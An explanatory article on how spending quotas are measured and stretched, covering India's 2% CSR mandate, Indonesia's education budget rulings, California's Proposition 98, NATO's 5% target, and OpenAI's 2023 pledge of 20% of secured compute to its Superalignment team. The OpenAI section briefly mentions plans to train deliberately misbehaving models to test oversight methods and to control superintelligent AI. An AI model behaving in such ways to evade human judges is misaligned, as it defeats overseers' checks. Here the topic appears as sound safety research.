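A covered company must spend at least 2% of its average net profit before tax over the three previous years. If it made 10, 20 and 30 crore rupees, the average is 20 crore and it must spend 4 million rupees. The calculation excludes profits from overseas branches, as well as dividends from other Indian companies that meet the duty themselves, according to *Section 135. Corporate Social Responsibility*, an annotated copy of the law as it stood in September 2026. Without the dividend exclusion, a group of companies could owe 2% twice on the same profit.

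Averaging makes the amount owed vary less from year to year, but whether a company owes anything depends on a single year. Suppose the example company's profit falls to 5 crore in the fourth year, and its sales and net worth are below the other thresholds. The average of 20, 30 and 5 is 18.3 crore, so it owes 0.37 crore, about 7% of its latest profit. If its profit had fallen to 4.9 crore instead, it would owe nothing.

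Dharmapala and Khanna found no substantial bunching below the threshold, perhaps because a growing firm gains little by postponing the duty for a year or two. The incentive to drop below the threshold was also weaker in the early years, when a company had to stay below every threshold for three years in a row before the duty ended.

Companies can choose from a long list of causes, including education, health, the environment and the arts. They can't count their normal business, benefits for their own employees, political donations, spending that another law requires or almost anything outside India. Sponsorship in return for marketing doesn't count either, although 1% for the Planet lets its members count some.

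### From explaining to paying

In 2009 the government issued voluntary CSR guidelines, which had little effect. News reports in August 2010 revealed that it was planning to make companies spend 2% of profit on CSR. Business groups objected, and by the end of the year the government was retreating to a "comply or explain" rule, which Parliament passed in 2013. A company that spent less than 2% had to give its reasons in its annual report. It faced a fine only if it gave no reasons, and the fine was 10,000 rupees plus 1,000 for each further day.

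Dharmapala and Khanna found usable reports for 53 of the top 100 companies in the first year. About a third had spent 2% or more, and nearly all the others gave reasons for falling short, which were often thin. Some wrote that the rule was new or that they had struggled to find worthy causes in time. Two years after the law took effect, 37 of the 100 largest companies were still spending less than 2%, according to figures from the auditor KPMG cited by Columbia Business School.

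In July 2019 Parliament voted to make companies hand over unspent money and to allow prison terms of up to three years for officers who defaulted. The finance minister backed away from criminal penalties the next month, and a 2020 law replaced them with civil ones. The two laws' amendments to section 135 took effect on the same day in January 2021, so the prison clause was replaced the day it came into force.

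A company that spends less than the required 2% must now explain why and transfer the unspent money. If the money belongs to a continuing project, the company must move it to a special bank account within 30 days of the end of the year and spend it within three years. Other unspent money must go within six months to a fund named in the law, such as the Prime Minister's relief fund.

The penalty for failing to transfer the money is twice the missing amount or 1 crore, whichever is less. If the example company kept its 0.4 crore, the penalty would be 0.8 crore, which is a good reason to pay. If a company kept 100 crore, the penalty would be only 1 crore, so it is a weak deterrent for the companies that owe the most. Officials can also order a company to correct the default, so it shouldn't be able to keep the money.

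A company may also carry forward any excess. If the example company spends 0.6 crore this year, it can spend 0.2 crore less later. This is fair to a company with an expensive project, but spending above 2% in one year may just be early payment of next year's 2%.

To exempt smaller companies, the government introduced a bill in March 2026 that would raise the profit threshold from 5 to 10 crore. The Pioneer's *Parliamentary panel suggests recommendations on corporate laws amendment bill* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee backed the change in August and also recommended letting small companies give goods or services instead of cash. In September the threshold was still 5 crore. A company with a steady profit of 6 crore owes 0.12 crore, so the change could exempt many companies without much reducing the total owed.

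### Did companies spend more?

Dharmapala and Khanna compared covered and exempt companies from 2012 to 2015, using the accounts of almost 4,000 firms. After the law took effect, the chance that a covered firm reported any CSR spending rose by 33 percentage points relative to exempt firms. Among firms with profits below 10 crore, the rise was only about 5 points, from about 8%.

Some of this increase may come from better reporting. Most companies didn't have to disclose CSR spending before the law took effect, and Dharmapala and Khanna treated missing figures as zero, so a firm that had given for years without disclosing it would look like a new donor in 2015. When they used only firms that had reported a figure, spending still rose by about 9.7 million rupees per covered firm, or 15% of the average among donors.

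Dharmapala and Khanna also compared firms just above and below the profit threshold in 2015 and estimated that the law raised spending by 2.7 million rupees per firm. That seems too high, because a firm with a steady profit of 5 crore owes only 1 million rupees. They urge considerable caution, because so few firms near the threshold reported any spending that a handful could have produced the result.

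### The cost to shareholders

The threshold is more useful for studying share prices, because investors had little other reason to treat a firm with a profit of 5.1 crore differently from one with 4.9 crore. Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, used this comparison and found that the law lowered the share prices of affected firms by 4.1% on average. Dharmapala and Khanna estimated a fall of 2.6% to 3.3% around the first news reports in August 2010, when investors expected that firms would have to spend the 2%, without the option of explaining why they had not.

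Taxes may partly explain why the fall was more than 2% when companies had to spend only 2% of profit. The 2% applies to profit before tax, and since 2014 companies have not been able to deduct CSR spending as a business expense. For a company taxed at 30%, the duty takes about 2.9% of after-tax profit. Investors in 2010 couldn't have known the eventual tax rules, but they could reasonably have expected additional costs for committees, consultants and paperwork.

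Manchiraju and Rajgopal found that companies that advertised heavily did not lose value. Dharmapala and Khanna suggest a possible reason, that these companies could cut advertising and get some of the same publicity from charitable work. They found that a smaller share of covered firms advertised at all after the law. If a company paid for a clinic with money it would have spent on billboards, the clinic still exists, but the law cost the company less than 2% of its profit.

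These estimates apply to fairly small firms near the threshold, so they are weak evidence about the effect on a large bank or oil company. They also measure only shareholders' losses, and a school that receives the money may gain more than the shareholders lose.

### Did the minimum become a ceiling?

Critics of section 135 believe it led India's most generous companies to lower their social spending towards the 2% minimum. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor, told Columbia Business School that people "start doing the bare minimum" once good behaviour is compulsory. The effect would resemble that of Britain's 0.7% aid target, which officials treated as a ceiling as well as a floor, and of the legal minimum for American health insurers, some of which may have lowered their spending towards it.

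The stock market regulator had already required the 100 largest listed companies to disclose their CSR spending in the year before the law took effect. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 profitable ones.

| Spending before the law | Companies | Average share of profit, before and after | Total spending, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% → 1.5% | 1,410 → 2,260 crore |
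| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% → 2.2% | 1,640 → 1,300 crore |

The ten generous companies cut their spending by ₹340 crore while the others added ₹850 crore, so the total rose. Before the law, the share of profit that companies spent varied widely. Afterwards, many spent almost exactly 2%.

Ten companies are a very small sample, and a company that gives unusually much in one year will often give less in the next. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this explanation by looking at companies that had spent between 1% and 2%, which was above the typical level for the group. If unusual years were the explanation, those companies should have cut their spending, but they raised it by about 0.4 percentage points. This is evidence against that explanation, but it can't rule out that some of the ten had an exceptional year.

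*Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) covers more companies over a longer period. *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (Tantri, 2023) gives the main figures for the five years before the law and the five years after it. Companies that had spent more than 2% of profit cut their average from 10.8% to 3.6%, while those that had spent less raised theirs from 0.7% to 2.2%.

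Generous companies that were too small for the law to cover also gave much less after 2014, either because something else reduced their giving or because they had been unusually generous in the earlier years. Rajgopal and Tantri therefore measured how much more the covered companies cut than the exempt ones. The difference was 7.87 million rupees per company, or about 30% of average spending before the law, which is a better estimate of the law's effect than the covered companies' two-thirds cut.

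Rajgopal and Tantri argue that companies that had given generously before the law cut back because giving no longer set them apart from their rivals as much. Once every large company had to give 2%, a company that gave 4% stood out less, and would have had to give even more to stand out as before. These companies increased their advertising by about 25%, which fits this explanation. Managers may also have come to see 2% as the proper amount, or lost some of their enthusiasm for giving once the law required it.

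It would count against the claim that 2% acts as a ceiling if exempt companies had cut their spending as much as covered ones, if generous companies had stayed well above 2% for years, or if few companies had settled at exactly 2%. Exempt companies did cut their spending, but by less. Generous companies moved closer to 2% but still averaged above it, at 2.2% in one study and 3.6% in the other.

Coal India, a state-owned mining company, is a clear exception to the claim. It reports spending Rs 7,276 crore from 2014–15 to 2025–26 against a requirement of Rs 5,795 crore, according to Prokerala's *Coal India Limited's annual CSR spend rises close to Rs 1,000 crore* (2026). That is about 2.5% of its average profit, and twelve years is too long for early payments to explain the excess. But a state-owned company may give more because ministers want it to, and Coal India has contributed heavily to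 government campaigns such as one to build school toilets.

Recent data on listed companies are less decisive. The number spending between 2% and 2.99% of profit rose by 26% in 2024–25, and the number spending between 2% and 2.10% rose by 25%, according to The New Indian Express' *CSR spending surges 17.5% to Rs 22,563 crore in FY25* (2026). So the number spending 2.10% or less grew slightly more slowly than the number spending above that. But growth rates don't measure how many companies were in each group to begin with, so most could still be at the minimum.

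The law led some companies that had been giving more than 2% of profit to cut back towards that level, but it led many more to increase their giving towards it, so "ceiling" is too strong a word for the 2% figure.

### Donations that return to the donor

A company can appear to meet the 2% requirement by giving to a charity that secretly returns most of the money. If the example company gives 0.4 crore and the charity hands 0.36 crore in cash to the family that controls the company, only 0.04 crore is left for good causes, and the other shareholders get none of the donation back.

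Dharmapala and Khanna discuss this risk but doubt that the law made it worse, because a dishonest family could already have used a sham charity before 2014. This is only partly convincing, because when shareholders ask why the company is giving money away at all, managers can now say the law requires it. Dharmapala and Khanna also expect charities to protest if a company reports donations it never made, but a sham charity has no reason to.

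Indian tax officials have documented the technique under a different law, which let companies deduct 175% of their donations to approved research institutes. After an inspection in 2015, an institute in Kolkata admitted that it had returned donations through brokers in exchange for a commission. Tax tribunals still let many donors keep their deductions, because officials couldn't prove that the cash had reached those particular companies. Officials would have the same difficulty proving that CSR money had been returned to a donor.

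The ministry tightened its CSR rules in 2021. Charities that carry out projects for companies must now register with the ministry, and each company's finance chief must certify that the money was spent as the board approved. Companies must also file a separate CSR report with the registrar of companies. Those required to spend an average of at least 10 crore a year on CSR must commission independent assessments of their larger projects, so the example company would be exempt. Registration makes it easier to trace a sham charity, but a finance chief who takes part in the fraud can still sign a false certificate. The parliamentary committee that reviewed the 2026 bill recommended creating a list of agencies that may not receive CSR money.

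### The case for the law

Defenders of the rule can point first to total spending, which reached Rs 40,794 crore in 2024–25, four times as much as a decade earlier, according to Business Today's *India's Rs 40,794 crore CSR economy* (2026). Listed companies accounted for Rs 22,563 crore of this. The number of listed companies reporting CSR spending grew by 20% that year, the fastest rise in a decade, according to an analysis by the rating agency Crisil cited in Webindia123's *CSR spending jumps 17.5%* (2026).

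Inflation and rising profits would have increased these sums even if companies had given the same share. But the share rose too, at least among companies that had given little. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022) summarises an early version of Rajgopal and Tantri's study and concludes that the law reduced total spending. Tantri later reported an 82% increase, which fits the other evidence much better.

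The law also requires the board of each company it covers to report what the company gave and explain any shortfall. Before 2014, outsiders usually couldn't find out how much a medium-sized Indian company gave. Much of the evidence against the law exists only because of these disclosures.

Companies may even benefit. Ghosh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Response to Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared manufacturers that had given less than 2% with similar exempt ones. Over the five years after the law, product sales at the covered companies rose by 11.5% relative to the others, and their profits improved. The effect is surprisingly large and hard to reconcile with the fall in share prices. For a company with a 10% profit margin, the duty costs 0.2% of sales. If spending so little reliably raised sales this much, more companies would surely have done it voluntarily.

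A simple 2% tax would have raised similar sums with less paperwork and left companies less room to cheat. Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that the mandate could still be better where companies pick projects more carefully than officials do, or where officials are more likely to steal the money. They add that politicians might press companies to support favoured causes.

Companies choose where the money goes, and poorer states get less of it. The five states with the most poverty receive 94 rupees of CSR money per person, compared with 455 in the five states with the least need, according to The Pioneer's *India's CSR spending reaches Rs 40,794 crore in FY25*. Section 135 encourages this because it directs companies to favour the areas where they operate, and most large companies operate in richer states. The same preference can help poor areas that have industry. Coal India spends at least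 80% of its CSR money within 25 kilometres of its mines and other sites, and several of the coal states are among India's poorest.

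## How do governments meet a spending share by changing what counts?

A government that has to spend a set share of its own budget often writes the list of what counts, or can ask voters or its allies to change it, whereas an Indian company has to accept Parliament's list of what counts as corporate social responsibility. Britain, for example, can count some of the cost of housing refugees in the UK towards its aid target, under rules it agreed with other donors. Governments usually make these changes in public and give reasons, some of them good.

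### Teachers' salaries in Indonesia

Since 2002 Indonesia's constitution has required the state to give education at least 20% of the national budget. A 2003 education law made this requirement harder to meet by excluding teachers' salaries from the 20%.

The government missed the target for years. In May 2007 the Constitutional Court ruled that the 11.8% in that year's budget was too low. One justice would have counted teachers' salaries toward the target (Constitutional Court, 2007).

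Two teachers from South Sulawesi then asked the court to count teachers' salaries as education spending. The government opposed them, although it stood to benefit. It argued that it already paid teachers from its civil service budget and that a larger education budget had nothing to do with their pay, according to the Constitutional Court's *Salaries Constitute a Component of an Education System* (2007). The teachers won in February 2008. Other teachers were so unhappy with the ruling that they considered asking the court to revoke it, Nurhayati (2008) reported in *Teachers oppose court ruling on education budget*. Critics feared that the government would have less reason to raise spending.

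Before the ruling, the 2008 education budget was Rp48 trillion, or 11.2% of the state budget, according to *Court rapped over ruling on education budget* (Maulia, 2008). Those figures imply a total budget of about Rp429 trillion, but the state planned to spend about Rp855 trillion that year. The calculation, which excluded salaries from education spending, must also have excluded about half of planned spending from the total.

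Indonesia's revised 2008 budget, which counted salaries, put education at about Rp154 trillion out of Rp990 trillion, or 15.6%. Counted spending had more than tripled within months, mostly because the government was counting more of what it already spent. The percentage rose much less because the total used to calculate it had more than doubled.

This was still short of 20%. NU Online's *Government told to heed MK`s ruling on educational budget* (2008) reports that the Indonesian Teachers Association won another case in August 2008, which required the government to provide the full share. The 2009 budget gave education about Rp207 trillion out of Rp1,037 trillion, or 20%. This was about a third more than in 2008, and because the 2008 figure already included salaries, most of the increase was probably new money. The critics were right that the first ruling made the target easier to reach,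 but the government still had to spend more to reach it.

### Free school meals

President Prabowo Subianto launched a free meals programme in 2025 that aims to feed 83 million schoolchildren and expectant mothers. It started with a budget of Rp71 trillion, which the government planned to raise to Rp171 trillion during the year, according to The Jakarta Post's *Free basic education ruling may strain budget, disrupt private school sector* (2025). The government counted the original Rp71 trillion as education spending.

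For 2026, Indonesia counted far more spending on free meals toward its education budget. Early reports put the meals at Rp335 trillion, almost half of the education budget, before the government corrected the figure, according to VOI's *MBG's Portion In The Education Budget Betrays The Constitution*. The final budget included Rp223 trillion for meals in an education total of Rp769 trillion, as Kontan's *Indonesia Court Bars Use of Education Budget to Fund Free Meals* (2026) reports.

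The table shows the education share with and without the meals (figures in Rp trillion). The 2027 figure for meals comes from the August draft of the budget.

| Year | State budget | Education | Meals within education | Share with meals | Share without meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3,621 | 724 | 71 | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| 2026 | 3,843 | 769 | 223 | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| 2027 | 4,106 | 824 | 240 | 20.1% | 14.2% |

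The reported share hardly moved, but the money for everything except meals fell from Rp653 trillion in 2025 to Rp546 trillion in 2026, a cut of 16%. Teddy Indra Wijaya, the cabinet secretary, said that no education programme had shrunk or stopped (Cabinet Secretariat, *Cabinet Secretary*, 2026). This may be true of the programmes that national ministries run, but most of the cut fell on transfers to local governments, which employ many of the country's teachers, and on payments into education endowment funds.

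Students and teachers challenged Indonesia's 2026 budget law in the Constitutional Court. One clause allowed the education budget to cover the operating costs of education, and its official explanation added nutritious meals. The House of Representatives (DPR RI, 2026) told the court that education spending is not limited to formal schooling and that feeding pupils is part of the national education system. The government also argued that better nutrition is part of education.

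This argument has some merit, since hungry children find it harder to learn. But clean water, welfare payments and school transport also help children learn, as *Ratio Decidendi Mahkamah Konstitusi dalam Putusan Nomor 40/PUU-XXIV/2026* (Nurjani, Budiaman and Sukarman, 2026) points out. If all of them counted, the 20% would protect very little. Abdullah Ubaid Matraji, an education campaigner who testified for the petitioners, proposed a narrower test, under which spending can't count if it falls outside all eight of Indonesia's national education standards. These cover matters such as teaching staff, buildings and assessment. He placed the meals under public health and social security instead, according to the Constitutional Court's *Petitioners’ Expert Denies Free Meal Program’s Intrinsic Value in Education System* (2026).

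Iman Zanatul Haeri, a history teacher, testified that the meals programme had coincided with pay cuts and the end of some teachers' contracts. The timing doesn't prove that the programme caused either, but it is consistent with the fall in transfers to local governments.

On 30 July 2026, Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled that free meals are not a main component of the cost of running education (Simanjuntak, 2026, *Tok! MK Perintahkan Anggaran MBG Dipisah dari Pos Pendidikan*). It left the 2026 budget in place but gave the government until the 2028 budget to separate meal spending from education spending. The judges recommended doing so in 2027 (The Star, 2026, *Education funds not for free meals, court rules*).

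The finance ministry chose the later date to avoid disrupting a budget it was already preparing, according to RRI's *Free Nutritious Meal Budget Shift to Start in 2028* (2026). Two weeks after the ruling, its draft 2027 budget put Rp240 trillion, or 29% of education money, into meals, Investortrust's *Prabowo Powers Massive $15.1B Free Meal Rollout in 2027 Budget* reports. Parliament passed a total budget of Rp4,106 trillion in September (Al Fiqri, 2026, *Sah! Paripurna DPR Tetapkan APBN 2027 Rp4.106 Triliun, Ekonomi Ditarget 6 Persen*). In October the deputy finance minister was still deciding how to divide the Rp824 trillion for education among ministries, local governments and endowment funds, according to Harian Jogja's *Anggaran Pendidikan 2027 Capai Rp824 Triliun, Ini Rinciannya* (2026).

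Separating the meals will be expensive. On the 2027 figures, education without meals would get Rp584 trillion, and 20% of the budget is Rp821 trillion. To close the gap, the government could move Rp237 trillion from other purposes or find about Rp297 trillion of new money, a larger sum because new money also enlarges the budget. It could also look for something else to count as education. The Jakarta Post's *Keep education funds in education* (2026) calls the separation a first step and the use of the money afterwards the bigger test.

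### California's school guarantee

Indonesia changed what counted as education spending. California changed the revenue from which it calculates the schools' share.

Proposition 98, which California's voters approved in 1988, guarantees schools and community colleges a minimum amount of funding each year. Economic conditions determine which of three formulas applies. In some years the state owes schools about 40% of its General Fund, the main account for its tax revenue, in addition to local property tax. In other years the minimum is the previous year's funding, including property tax, adjusted for attendance and for growth in either personal income or state revenue.

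Suppose the General Fund takes in $100 billion and schools are due 40% of it, or $40 billion. The state then moves $5 billion of sales tax to a separate fund for counties, so the General Fund falls to $95 billion and the schools' guarantee to $38 billion. Taxpayers pay the same, but schools lose $2 billion. They may lose money in later years too, because the other two versions of the formula build on the previous year's funding. If the version tied to personal income had applied, moving the sales tax would have made no difference.

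California did something very similar in 2011, when Governor Jerry Brown and the legislature made counties responsible for many lower-level offenders and some social services. To pay for this, they gave the counties about $5.1 billion a year of state sales tax. They then left that money out of the Proposition 98 calculation, which lowered the guarantee by about $2.1 billion.

The California School Boards Association and several school districts sued, arguing that the legislature couldn't shrink a constitutional guarantee by paying a general tax into a different account. The state replied that the money was no longer its to spend, because counties needed it to carry out the duties they had taken on. This was a better reason than most, because the money did leave the state's control. But schools lost $2.1 billion without being relieved of any duties.

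A San Francisco judge sided with the state in 2012. That November, voters ended the dispute by approving Proposition 30, which wrote the exclusion of the counties' money into the constitution. It also raised income tax on high earners and sales tax on everyone, and these new taxes did count towards the guarantee. If they raised $6 billion a year, 40% of that would be $2.4 billion, slightly more than schools had lost. However, the exclusion has no end date, and the taxes were temporary. Voters later extended the income tax increase to 2030 but let the sales tax increase expire.

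The state can also use other governments' money to meet the guarantee. In 1992 and 1993, when it was short of cash, it redirected about $3.6 billion a year in property tax from cities, counties and other local bodies to schools. Property tax counts towards the guarantee in years when the formula builds on past funding, so the state could cut its own contribution by about the same amount. Schools received roughly what they would have otherwise.

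### NATO's 5%

NATO's members agreed to their target of 5% of GDP at a summit in The Hague in June 2025, after President Trump demanded that figure. Most of them could not have promised 5% under the existing definition of defence spending. Splitting the target into 3.5% for core defence and 1.5% for related spending allowed them to agree.

The related part covers protecting critical infrastructure, defending computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, supporting innovation and strengthening the arms industry. Governments had military reasons for including these. A tank can't reach the front if the bridges on the way can't carry it, and an enemy may attack power stations or undersea cables before it attacks soldiers. But most countries would repair bridges and protect power stations even if they had no army, and the summit declaration does not specify how much of a civilian project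 may count.

Italian ministers suggested that a planned €13.5 billion bridge between Sicily and the mainland had military value, which could have allowed Italy to count it towards its NATO spending pledge. In September 2025 the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, objected to countries taking a very expansive view of defence-related spending, and mentioned bridges with no strategic military value. Italy's transport ministry then said it had no plans to use defence money for the bridge.

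The bridge would not have helped much anyway. Spread over eight years, it would cost about €1.7 billion a year, or 0.08% of Italy's GDP. Italy would need about twenty such projects at once to reach 1.5%.

Britain has found the related target much easier. In June 2025 its government said it expected to reach 4.1% in 2027, with 2.6% for core defence and 1.5% for security and resilience. That 1.5% would meet the whole related target eight years early. Some of it may be new spending, but most was probably already in place or planned, because two years is little time to add so much.

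### What limits the 3.5%

Core defence is much harder to stretch, because NATO has a common definition of it. Spending must be "specifically to meet the needs" of a country's own armed forces, its allies' forces or the alliance. If a project has both civilian and military uses, only the military part counts, and the government must be able to identify or estimate it. Suppose a country builds a road bridge for €100 million, including €10 million to make it strong enough for tanks. It has a case for counting the €10 million as core defence, but it might try to count all €100 million as related spending.

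The definition excludes civil defence, such as public shelters. Police and coastguards count only to the extent that they have military training and equipment, can serve under military command and could realistically deploy abroad.

Members send their figures to NATO in a common format, and NATO publishes totals that can differ from the countries' own. Each member must also submit annual plans for reaching 3.5%. A country that filled its core budget with doubtful items would still have to explain why it lacked the tanks or air defences NATO had assigned it to provide.

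NATO's definition of defence spending leaves governments some room to change what they count. Military pensions qualify, though they buy no current capability. In 2015 Britain began reporting several items it had previously left out, including about £820 million of war pensions. The House of Commons Defence Committee accepted that NATO's rules allowed this, but concluded that Britain would have missed the 2% target without the changes.

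Spain's plan for spending 2% of GDP on defence in 2025 allotted only about 19% of an extra €10.5 billion to weapons, and another 17% to equipment that could also help in floods and fires. Spain's emergency response unit is part of the armed forces' command structure, so its equipment can count as defence spending even if the unit spends most summers fighting wildfires. Critics thought this was too broad a definition of defence, but NATO still put Spain at 2% for the year.

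### When a wider definition is fair

A wider definition can correct a real mistake. Measuring education spending without teachers' salaries is odd, because they are usually the largest cost of running a school. Threats also change, and a definition of defence that left out computer networks would now have an important gap.

Widening the definition while keeping the same rate lowers the amount the government has to spend on everything that counted before. The meals took up 5.8% of Indonesia's 2026 budget. To count them as education spending without lowering the minimum for the rest of education, the government would have needed to raise the education minimum from 20% to 25.8%.

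California sometimes adjusts the percentage to offset such changes, a procedure it calls rebenching. When it began expanding transitional kindergarten, an extra year of public school for four-year-olds, in 2022, it raised the schools' percentage of the General Fund to cover the additional pupils. The same method works when the base shrinks. In the earlier example, raising the rate from 40% to 42.1% would have kept the guarantee at $40 billion after the sales tax left the General Fund. California did not make this adjustment for the money it gave to counties in 2011.

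NATO raised its spending target when it widened the definition, and it kept a separate minimum for core defence, so members can't count roads or computer networks towards what they must spend on their armed forces. The new 5% target still looks more ambitious than it is, because a country that met the old 2% target and already spends 1.5% of GDP on related items needs to add only 1.5% of GDP, not 3%.

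## What did OpenAI promise in 2023, and what did it deliver?

In a blog post on 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced an AI safety research team called Superalignment and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The pledge came without the common definition or yearly plans that NATO asks of its members. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, and people familiar with the team's work told a reporter that it had never received anything close to 20%.

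The team was meant to find ways of controlling superintelligence, AI much more capable than any human. Existing training methods relied on people to judge what an AI system did, and OpenAI expected this to fail once the systems were much smarter than their judges. It planned to build an AI that could do alignment research (making AI systems follow human intentions) about as well as a person. It would then run that AI on vast amounts of compute, so the team needed chips at least as much as staff. The team would also train some models to misbehave on purpose, to check that its methods could catch them.

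### What the wording left open

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the same post. In the opening paragraph, it announced the team and dedicated the 20% "to this effort", so a reader would naturally expect the team to get the compute. Further down, it dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years and said it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could give part of the compute, perhaps most of it, to other teams under the second version.

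The base is unclear too. A company can secure compute by buying chips, renting them or signing a contract for chips that nobody has made yet. Suppose OpenAI had 10,000 chips running in July 2023 and a contract for 20,000 more. The 20% pledge could cover 2,000 chips or 6,000. OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it had secured, or whether it counted future deliveries.

Even with an agreed number of chips, the pledge's four-year period can be read in two ways. If OpenAI lent the team 2,000 of its 10,000 chips for all four years, the team would get 8,000 chip-years of computing. If OpenAI instead spread a fifth of one year's computing over the four years, the team would get 2,000 chip-years, or 500 chips at a time. The first reading gives the team four times as much computing as the second.

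The team apparently never learned which reading was right. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, Kahn (2024) quotes a source familiar with the team's work who listed several possibilities. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

OpenAI also didn't specify a unit for measuring compute. An old chip does less computing in an hour than a new one, so a share of chips can differ from a share of calculations. OpenAI didn't name anyone to check the compute either. This is odd because the same post set a fairly demanding test for the research, which was that OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if it could convince the machine learning and safety community. It could have asked an outsider to confirm the compute as well.

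### A fixed amount in a growing company

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, where a unit is an amount of computing that can be used only once. The pledge is then 20 units, or 5 a year. Suppose also that the company uses 100 units in the first year and that its use grows 2.5-fold each year. That growth rate is only illustrative. If use tripled each year, as Josh You estimates, the pledge's share of each year's use would fall faster.

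| What safety research gets | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units a year | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 20 |
| 20 units a year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 80 |
| 20% of all compute used | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 507 |
| *Whole company's use, in units* | *100* | *250* | *625* | *1,562* | *2,537* |

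Anyone who thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute expected about 25 times the amount in the first row. OpenAI could keep the narrowest version of its promise by giving safety research no compute for three years and 1.3% of its compute in the fourth year.

Delaying the compute would do the company little harm, but it could seriously set back the research. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years because it believed superintelligence could arrive this decade. Researchers need early experiments to decide which ideas deserve a larger test, and compute that arrives in the last few months is too late for those experiments.

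OpenAI's pledge was based on the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so its later purchases don't add to what it promised. In a letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle, along with at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia.

### Why many people heard a fifth of everything

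Some readers understood immediately what the 20% was measured against. Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* described it as 20% of the company's "currently secured compute power". Others left out the pledge's words "to date", which fixed the amount. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, told its newsletter's readers that the team had "20% of OpenAI's compute", and Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, also wrote of 20% of the company's compute resources.

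The South China Morning Post made a different mistake by dropping "to date" from OpenAI's phrase "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It reported 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include future purchases. In the original, the four years describe when OpenAI would dedicate the compute, but the wording is easy to misread because it puts two phrases about time next to each other.

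People are also used to pledges that grow with the payer's income. OpenAI's was closer to a fixed amount delivered in instalments, and stating it as an amount, such as "20 units", would have been clearer. But OpenAI may not have wanted to reveal how much compute it had, and a percentage let it sound precise without doing so.

The misunderstanding probably helped OpenAI. Its post was also a job advertisement, and a fifth of all compute is a better offer to a researcher than a fifth of what OpenAI had already secured, which would soon look small. Nothing in the post suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, since the first paragraph includes the words "to date". But OpenAI could easily have corrected the error once newspapers and safety groups began to repeat it.

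### What the team received

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Both left in May 2024. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" in recent months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", CNN (2024) reported. This is the best public evidence that the team was short of compute, because Leike co-led it and spoke under his own name. But he didn't mention the 20% or say how much compute the team received, and a team can struggle for compute even when its employer has kept its promise.

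Kahn's article appeared four days later and went much further. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI never set aside the promised compute. The team got a far smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

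OpenAI refused the team's requests for more compute, so the shortfall cannot be explained by the team having too little use for it. The team had only about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it and might have struggled to use a fifth of the company's chips, but it would not have kept asking for more if it had simply lacked ideas for large experiments. It published some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but according to one source, the shortage held back its more ambitious projects.

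Most of the sources thought the problem grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and soon had to take him back. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One source said the shortages had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true if the team was always short of compute but had a better advocate in its first few months.

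Kahn did not name his sources, who feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. People who were refused more compute may also exaggerate how badly their employer treated them. Still, they had little to gain by talking. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it, although Altman said the company had never done so and was changing the paperwork. The sources' account is hard to dismiss because several people took that risk and told much the same story.

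Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more exact figure in a 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, they reported that the team got only around 1% to 2% of compute, on the oldest hardware.

If this means 1% to 2% of everything OpenAI was using at the time, the team in the illustration received 1 to 2 units of compute a year. That is 20% to 40% of what an even split of the 20 units over four years would have given it, and 5% to 10% of what it would have got at 20 units a year. If most of the chips were old, its share of the actual calculations was even lower. Yet the table's second row allows for 1% in the first year. Because the pledge had no schedule, OpenAI could have given the team almost no compute for its entire ten months without missing a deadline.

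### OpenAI's defence

Two months after Kahn's article, Brian Schatz and four other U.S. senators (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage was. Like many others, they had misread the base, although they cited the original post.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers’ concerns* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied for the company. OpenAI told the senators that it was upholding the commitment, which it had "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not just to one team. Altman said the same publicly. The table compares this reply with the 2023 post.

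| | Post of July 2023 | Reply of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 20% | At least 20% |
| Base | Compute secured by July 2023 | Compute OpenAI "had secured" |
| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety |
| Period | Four years | "A multi-year period" |
| Who gets it | A new team, with help from many others | Safety efforts across the company |

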